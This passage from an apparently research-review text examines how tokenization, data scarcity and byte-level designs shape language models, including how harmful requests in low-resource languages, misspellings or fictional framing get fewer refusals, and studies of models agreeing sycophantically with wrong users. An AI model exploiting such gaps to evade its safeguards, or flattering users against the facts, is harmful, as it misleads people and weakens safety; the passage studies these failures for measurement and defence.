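Oppong and colleagues also warn that fragmentation may have distorted their measurements, especially for Amharic, where models often repeated the prompt or wrote corrupted characters. They treat fragmentation as a possible confounder (another factor that could produce the same pattern) but did not test its effect.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a strong harm signal shared across languages in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They compared harmful requests with harmless near-copies in English and five Indian languages. In layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions. Before scaling, the English direction was longer (37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages), so the difference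 between harmful and harmless requests was clearer in English.

The refusal forms later. Kompella and Mahajan compared activations when the model refused and when it complied, and found that the difference was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. Adding the harm direction in layer 10 for a single pass had no lasting effect on the output. When they added it at every step of the answer, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of harmless requests.

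Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its specialized subnetworks, called experts. In layer 11, the experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages, but by the last layer they hardly overlapped. This could explain how a model can detect harmful requests in two languages but refuse them in only one.

The last layer's attention also reduced refusals. When Kompella and Mahajan halved its output, the model refused 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, while its perplexity on ordinary English text rose by 9 percent. They did not vary the tokenizer or the number of tokens, so fragmentation could have weakened the harm signal earlier. But the results suggest the model loses much of the refusal after it has combined the tokens into a meaning.

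### The case against the tokenizer

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that fragmentation causes unsafe behaviour, in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They tested six models for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, in 38 languages on 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities. For each prompt, they wrote one response that agreed with the user and one that did not, and recorded which one the model gave a higher probability. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of cases in which this was the agreeing response. "Hardly covered" refers to five languages that are almost absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao.

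| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Hardly covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Shah and colleagues report that sycophancy rises with fragmentation in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They cite Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M as further evidence, since these models have tokenizers suited to Indian languages, and most of the low-resource languages in the test are Indian. But both models also learned from more text in those languages, which could explain the result equally well. The researchers' regression includes each language's resource group, family and script but not its fragmentation, so it cannot show that fragmentation has an effect beyond those factors.

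Their measure of preference, the average log-probability per token, also depends on the tokenizer, because the number of tokens in a response can change the result. Suppose the agreeing response has a total log-probability of −20 over 10 tokens, an average of −2.0. If the other response has a total of −24 over 15 tokens, its average is −1.6, and the measure shows a preference for it. If it has the same total over 10 tokens, its average is −2.4, and the measure shows a preference for the agreeing response. The model would appear to have become sycophantic although neither response's probability had changed.

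A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing response about half the time, and several of the high rates are close to that. Such a model would also do equally badly on harmless and dangerous topics, which is the pattern Shah and colleagues found. But lack of understanding doesn't easily explain why several models chose the agreeing response more than 70 percent of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

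*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) also suggests tokenization as a cause but does not test this. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English and 35 to 55 percent in four West African languages. The test used only 14 prompts per language, and a program identified refusals mainly from English phrases, so it could miss a refusal in Yoruba. The English prompts were direct, while the others presented the request as history, folklore or fiction, so the framing changed along with the language.

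Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, checked one possible tokenizer fault. They gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o label each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label in only 12.8 percent of cases. Requiring all 12 to match is a strict test. Even if each response independently had an 85 percent chance of getting the expected label, all 12 would match only about 14 percent of the time.

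Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked whether the tokenizers lacked some of the characters by running 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenizers, and found no unknown tokens. They conclude that missing script coverage is unlikely to explain the inconsistent labels. But the two tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, which were not among the ten models tested. Counting unknown tokens also doesn't measure fragmentation, since a byte-level tokenizer can represent every character and still split each word into a dozen pieces.

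### Fragmentation or scarce data?

Languages that a tokenizer splits heavily usually have little training text and even fewer safety examples. Missing refusals would therefore correlate with fragmentation even if scarce data alone caused them. Arnett and Bergen faced the same difficulty in separating the effects of word structure and data size.

Some of Aziz and colleagues' figures fit poorly with fragmentation as the only cause. Qwen refused 22.9 percent of harmful requests in Swahili and 41.4 percent in Sinhala, although its tokenizer probably splits Swahili much less, since Swahili uses Latin letters and Sinhala has its own script. Llama refused about 40 percent in both languages. The researchers did not report tokens per word, which would have allowed a direct comparison between fragmentation and refusal rates.

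One inexpensive test would be to split harmful English requests into as many tokens per word as their Yoruba versions and see whether the same model still refuses them. If it refused nearly all of them, a high number of tokens could not by itself explain the failures in Yoruba. If it refused fewer, the result would be less clear, because the English splits would be unfamiliar to the model, whereas the Yoruba tokens are the ones its tokenizer normally produces.

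A more conclusive experiment would train four models on the same safety examples, varying only the tokenizer and the amount of Yoruba text. Two models would have a tokenizer with few Yoruba entries, and two would have one with many. Within each pair, one model would learn from a small amount of Yoruba text and the other from a large amount. Comparing models trained on the same text would show the effect of fragmentation, and comparing models with the same tokenizer would show the effect of data. The researchers would also have to test comprehension and harmless requests, so that they did not mistake general confusion for a loss of safety. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study can't separate the effects of fragmentation and data, and that doing so would take controlled experiments of this kind.

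### Adding tokens to a finished model

Developers can reduce fragmentation by adding entries to an existing model's vocabulary, without training a new one from scratch. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this for LFM2, a Liquid AI model whose vocabulary of 65,000 entries mainly serves English, code and seven other languages. The developers prioritized the languages that the old tokenizer split most heavily, including Hindi, Thai and Bengali. Text in these languages now takes substantially fewer tokens, while English and code take about as many as before. A larger vocabulary avoids taking entries away from other languages, but it adds embeddings that the model has to store and learn.

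Choosing the new vocabulary entries is difficult when there is little text to count words in. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses detokenization as a guide. The researchers observed in several languages, from English to Gujarati, that models assemble whole words as well as parts of words that have no token of their own. Their method, FragMend, adds such parts to the vocabulary, even if they never occur as separate words in the training text.

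A token for a word part that the model already assembles from smaller tokens should be easier to learn than one for an unfamiliar string, and it can shorten the token sequences of many words. But the same part can have different meanings in different words, so a single representation may not suit them all.

Adding tokens could also affect refusals, because a Hindi request would then reach the model in tokens that were not available during its original safety training. Developers should therefore test harmful and harmless requests before and after the change. They usually train the expanded model on more text in the affected languages, which could improve its answers regardless of the new tokens. A fair comparison would also train the original model on the same text, using its old tokenizer.

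## Models that differ only in their tokenizer, or have none

Researchers can isolate the tokenizer's effect by training several models that differ in nothing else. Altıntaş and colleagues did this with 14 existing tokenizers, but they trained only base models, which have had no safety training. Their results therefore concern how well a model handles altered text, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

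### Fourteen tokenizers and 5,000 altered questions

Their test, TokSuite, has about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Most come from 40 simple ones, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and then altered in ways that occur in real use. The researchers chose questions that most of the models answered correctly in their normal form. They report the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

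loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy on altered text) / normal accuracy.

The table shows the relative losses for eight of the models, each named after its tokenizer. For example, a model that falls from 80 to 60 percent has lost 25 percent. "Noise" includes typing and scanning errors, missing spaces and look-alike letters. "Styled characters" are special Unicode forms such as circled or double-struck letters.

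| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Foreign keyboard or script (%) | English spelling and grammar errors (%) | English noise (%) | Noise in other languages (%) | Styled characters (%) | Average, all categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 23 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 51 | 17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 30 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 53 | 22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 34 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 30 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 55 | 24 |
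| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 33 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 55 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 33 | 11 | 15 | 24 | 59 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 32 | 14 | 16 | 25 | 57 | 26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 33 | 18 | 14 | 21 | 54 | 27 |

Writing the Chinese questions in Latin letters reduced performance by between 46 percent, with ByT5, and 67 percent, with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Switching from simplified to traditional Chinese characters reduced it by only 11 percent on average.

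Spelling errors separated the designs most clearly in Turkish, where performance fell 4 percent with TokenMonster, 10 percent with ByT5 and 41 percent with mBERT, an older multilingual tokenizer. Misplaced spaces can also change the tokens a great deal. Moving the space in *gün sayısı* ("number of days") one letter to the right turns Llama's two tokens [gün, sayısı] into four, [gü, ns, ay, ısı]. Removing spaces reduced performance by an average of 17 percent in English and 53 percent in Chinese written in Latin letters.

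Styled characters hurt every model except XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts them to plain letters. The conversion discards information, since a superscript 2 becomes an ordinary 2. It also does not cover upside-down text, where XGLM had the largest loss of all, at 87 percent.

Small differences in mathematical notation can also change a model's answer. All 14 models correctly identified *m^3* as a unit of volume. Only eight did when dollar signs marked it as a formula, and only two did when the 3 was also in braces. These results come from a single question.

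### Vocabulary size, design or training?

Vocabulary size explains little of this. TokenMonster and Phi-3 have almost the same number of entries, but TokenMonster's average loss was 17 percent and Phi-3's was 25 percent. XGLM and Gemma 2 have about eight times as many entries, and their losses were between those two or slightly above Phi-3's. TokenMonster did well even though it was built from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it usually gives a word the same tokens with or without a capital letter or a leading space, which avoids most duplicate entries.

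They conclude that the tokenizer's design matters more for robustness than a model's size, training time or data, but their results support a weaker claim. When they trained the Llama version three times from different random starting values, it lost 24, 26 and 27 percent. Eleven of the other designs lost between 22 and 26 percent, so many of the differences between designs are no larger than those between repeated runs. Only TokenMonster clearly differed from the rest.

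Training also seems to matter more than they acknowledge. Their model with Qwen 3's tokenizer lost 26 percent, while Qwen3-8B, which uses the same tokenizer but is larger and was trained on far more text, lost only 11 percent. That gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers.

A small relative loss doesn't mean that a model does well on altered text, either. TokenMonster's model lost a smaller share mostly because it started lower, answering 76 percent of the normal questions correctly, compared with 88 percent for Qwen 3's. If each model's accuracy fell by its average relative loss, they would score about 63 and 65 percent on altered text. The same rough calculation puts all 14 models between 62 and 67 percent.

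Existing tokenizers also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of a design is responsible. Meister trained new tokenizers, varying the training text, the algorithm and the rules for splitting text before tokenization. In models that used these tokenizers, measures of how a tokenizer handles digits and line breaks correlated with accuracy on tasks. Measures of how evenly it uses its vocabulary were better indicators of how well a model predicts text.

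The 14 models would be a good starting point for the missing safety experiment. Researchers could give them all the same post-training, including the same refusal training, and then compare which altered requests each one refuses.

### One token instead of two

Training a new model for every tokenizer is expensive. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of a single vocabulary entry within one model. The method uses the fact that BPE adds tokens in a fixed order until it reaches a limit set by the developer, such as 32,000. Running BPE past this limit shows which tokens would have come next.

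The last strings added to the tokenizer's vocabulary and the first ones left out are about equally common in the text. But the model receives a string just inside the cutoff as one token and a string just outside it as two. If the model predicts the first group much better, a difference in training data is unlikely to be the reason. Economists often use this method, called regression discontinuity, for example to compare students who barely passed an exam with those who barely failed.

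Let k be a string's place in the order and W be 1 if it is inside the limit and 0 if it is outside. The researchers fitted

average log-probability of the string = f(k) + ψW

to strings within a window of 5,000 around the limit. The function f is a straight line that captures the gradual change from more to less common strings, and ψ is the jump at the limit.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the log-probability was −7.72 just inside the limit and −10.60 just outside, a jump of 2.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm). To convert this into a ratio of probabilities, one raises e to that power, which gives about 17.8. In models with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1 nat:

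log p₁ − log p₀ = 1, so p₁ / p₀ = e¹ ≈ 2.7.

A string with a probability of 0.0027 as one token would therefore have a probability of about 0.001 as two.

A perfect model would show no jump, because it would give a string the same probability however the tokenizer split it. The effect should therefore shrink as a model improves. In the small model, it dropped sharply in the first 2,000 training steps but then slowly grew. Larger models showed a smaller effect, but the models with 340 and 850 million parameters differed little, and even the largest showed no decline during training. Lesci and colleagues think the effect may be a lasting property of language models. All their models are small by current standards and were trained only on English, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

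This is the clearest evidence that how text is split into tokens itself changes a model's behaviour, which matters for any study that compares the probabilities of particular words. If a model seems less likely to begin its answer with a refusal in Yoruba than in English, part of the gap could arise because the refusal's first word is one token in English and three in Yoruba. But the estimate covers only how well a model predicts a string, not whether it understands a prompt less well when a word in it is split into two tokens.

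### Reading numbers and writing them

A tokenizer splits both the text a model reads and the text it writes, and most studies can't separate the effects of the two. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separates them by training small transformers to add three-digit numbers. Each model read the numbers either as single tokens or digit by digit and, independently of this, had to write the answer either as one token or as three.

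How a tokenizer splits a number changes what the model has to compute in one step. A model that writes 578 as a single token needs all three digits at once, and if one is wrong, the whole answer counts as wrong in training. A model that writes each digit as its own token can compute them one at a time, and training corrects each digit separately.

The researchers wrote all numbers backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then writes the units first, so no digit depends on a carry from a later one. They trained linear probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the model begins its answer, to find out which digits of the answer the activations already contained. The table shows the results for the most accurate versions of each model.

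| Numbers in the problem | Number in the answer | Accuracy (%) | Digits the probes could read at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| three tokens | three tokens | 100.0 | first |
| one token | three tokens | 98.6 | first |
| three tokens | one token | 98.9 | all three |
| one token | one token | 85.3 | all three |

In the models that write separate digits, final-layer probes at the equals sign scored 10 to 18 percent on the second and third digits, where guessing would score 10 percent. These models almost always add correctly, but they compute the later digits after the equals sign, so a researcher who probed only the equals sign might conclude that they cannot add. In the models that write whole numbers, the same probes recover the complete answer because the model has to write all of it next. This could be mistaken for a more powerful way of adding.

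Llama 3 and OLMo 2 encode a three-digit number as one token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 use one token per digit. If a probe finds the tens digit at the equals sign in Llama but not in Gemma, the difference in tokenizers may fully explain the result. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models' tokenizers split numbers. Another 83 didn't mention it even though they compared models that split numbers differently.

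The researchers argue that how the answer is split into tokens matters, and that how the problem is split hardly does. The probe results support this when numbers are written backwards. The accuracies fit less well, since the two models that write whole numbers scored 98.9 and 85.3 percent. With the digits in their normal order, the probe results also depended on the input. In 347 + 285 = 632, the first digit is 6 and not 5 because of a carry, so the model has to look ahead before it writes anything. Among the models that write single digits, probes could read the second digit 29 percent of the time if the problem was split into digits, and 69 percent if it was split into whole numbers. Llama's accuracy at adding ten-digit numbers also nearly doubled in an earlier experiment that changed only how the problem was split.

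These models had only four layers and a single task. Researchers who study arithmetic in larger models should still probe each digit at the step where the model is about to write it, and check how each model splits numbers into tokens before comparing models.

### Models that read bytes

A model could avoid most of these problems by having no learned vocabulary. *ByT5* (2021) adapted an existing multilingual model, mT5, to process raw bytes with as few changes as possible. Every byte has its own position, which makes the input long. In TokSuite's sample texts, an English word takes 4.4 bytes on average and a Farsi word 7.7, so words still take up more positions in some languages than in others.

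Later designs shorten the input by grouping bytes inside the model. The simplest method uses groups of a fixed size, but *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) notes that these often cut through units of meaning. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) from Meta, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Byte Latent Transformer*, forms groups according to how predictable the text is. As *KazByte* (2026) explains, a small language model first estimates the probability p(v) that the next byte has the value v. Its uncertainty is the entropy

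H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

An entropy H above a threshold starts a new group, called a patch. Suppose the threshold is 1 bit. In the middle of a familiar word, the small model may give one letter a probability of 99 percent and another letter 1 percent. The entropy is then 0.08 bits, so the patch continues. At the start of a new word, 16 letters might be equally likely, which gives an entropy of 4 bits and starts a new patch.

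A small encoder turns each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. The large transformer does most of the computation, but it processes far fewer positions than there are bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters and report that they matched models with ordinary tokens.

H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), has a part that estimates for each position whether a new group should start there. This part is trained together with the rest of the network, so H-Net needs no separate model to find the boundaries. H-Net can also combine these groups into larger ones in a second stage. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), two stages that each shorten the text to a third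 reduce it to about a ninth of its original length.

### What bytes gain and what they cost

Bytes help most with spelling. In TokSuite, the ByT5 version lost 4 percent on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11 percent. Its overall loss of 22 percent was close to the average of 24, although it was trained on far less text than the others. On styled characters it did no better than the rest, because a circled *a* and a plain *a* have different bytes. BLT lost 21 percent, the same as Llama-3.2-1B, but these two models also differ in their training.

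The benefit for tasks that involve letters can be much larger. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and token models with the same basic architecture and up to 3 billion parameters. On CUTE, a test of tasks such as inserting letters into words, the byte models scored over 99 percent at every size, while the token models scored between 70 and 81 percent. The byte models also predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models given the same amount of computation, because a typical token covers about four bytes and a byte model has to process each one.

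Developers can also convert a finished model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) turned Qwen3.8-27B into a pure byte model by replacing its vocabulary and embeddings and then continuing its training for about a week on eight processors. Without step-by-step reasoning, the new model did about as well as the original on four of seven general tests and lost 4 to 6 points on two others. Its score rose by 8.8 points on CUTE and by 12.2 points on a similar test in Chinese. But it lost some knowledge of how Chinese characters sound and how many strokes they have, and it wrote Chinese at a quarter of the original speed. It also had new faults, such as stopping partway through a character's bytes and producing invalid text.

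Grouping bytes restores much of the speed, and *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) adds a way for such models to predict several bytes at once. However, grouping also loses much of the skill with letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters in which some layers process every byte and others process only one position per word. They then trained these models further, either on letter tasks alone or on ordinary text with 1 percent letter tasks mixed in.

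| Model | CUTE, letter tasks alone (%) | CUTE, mixed training (%) | Training speed | Output speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers alternating | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| One byte layer, then 18 word layers, then five byte layers | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The third design is the closest to BLT and to the models in *Bolmo* (2025), which began as ordinary token models. After mixed training, the third design was worse with letters than the model with an ordinary tokenizer. On CUTE, BLT scores 54.1 percent. Bolmo scores 78.6 percent, and the token model it came from scores 72.9 percent.

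Attention seems to be the main reason. In a smaller model with ten word layers, the average CUTE score was 0.1 percent. When Edman and Fraser let attention in those layers reach every byte, the score rose to 44.0 percent. Letting the MLPs process every byte instead raised it only to 2.6 percent. Attention evidently has to reach individual letters throughout the model's layers, not only at the start.

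Ordinary models sometimes have access to spelling by accident. Edman and Fraser cite earlier work in which token models scored close to 100 percent on letter tasks in Amharic, probably because their tokenizers have no merges for its script and split it into bytes. This splitting exposes the spelling, but it also means Amharic text takes more computation to process.

### Boundaries that form inside the model

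*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calls the groups in models such as BLT latent tokens, because they exist only in the model's internal representation. These groups could bring back some of the problems that bytes were meant to solve. A typing error should make the next letter harder for BLT's small model to predict, which raises the entropy and may break the word into more patches. A name may also be easier to predict the second time it appears in a text, and so be grouped differently. A probe trained on one grouping could fail on another.

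Learned groups may not match units of meaning either. In the study of jointly trained tokenizers, H-Net's boundaries rarely fell between roots and endings. *SOMBRERO* (2026) develops ways to measure and steer where such boundaries fall, but researchers still have to record them for every text because they can't look them up in a fixed vocabulary.

A model without built-in grouping may still form its own. Wang, Luo and colleagues had their byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, and the model attended to the same position for several letters in a row. This resembles detokenization in ordinary models, where the last token of a word comes to represent the whole word.

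To test whether the byte model could work with groups of about four bytes, they replaced the activations in each group with their average, but only in layers 21 to 27 of 28. The model did almost as well as before on several tasks, without retraining. A token model did much worse under the same treatment, though the comparison may be unfair because averaging four bytes affects about one word, while averaging four tokens can blur several. The byte model's result still suggests that by these layers the model no longer needs a separate activation for every letter.

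An interpretability researcher would therefore still have to find the position and layer at which the model represents the whole word, and would have about four times as many positions to search. An SAE trained on single byte positions might learn many features for letters and common endings, just as current SAEs learn features for frequent tokens.

### Would bytes remove the blind spots?

No published study seems to have tested refusals in a byte-level model or trained an SAE on one, so we have to infer the effects of using such models from how they work.

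Some problems should disappear in a pure byte model. A text has only one sequence of bytes, so there are no non-canonical tokenizations, and re-encoding a saved answer always reproduces the original positions. *Word* is the same four bytes whether or not a space precedes it. Under-trained tokens are nearly impossible, apart from the few byte values that valid text never uses.

Removing the tokenizer would leave other problems. A misspelled or translated request would still have different bytes from the original, and the safety examples may still cover only standard English. Models also refused commands more reliably than questions when every word was spelled normally. Switching to bytes would not change that or add training text in Yoruba.

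The converted Qwen model allows an unusually direct test of this because it has the same architecture as the original, started from its weights, and learned conversation entirely from examples the original wrote. Researchers could give both versions the same harmful and harmless requests in standard spelling, with typing errors, and in several languages, and check whether each version understands them. If the byte version refused misspelled harmful requests more reliably but did no better in Yoruba, the tokenizer would probably explain much of the original's failure on misspellings but little of its failure in Yoruba. The extra training could also have changed the byte version's refusals, so a fair test would include a copy of the original that received the same training with its old tokenizer.
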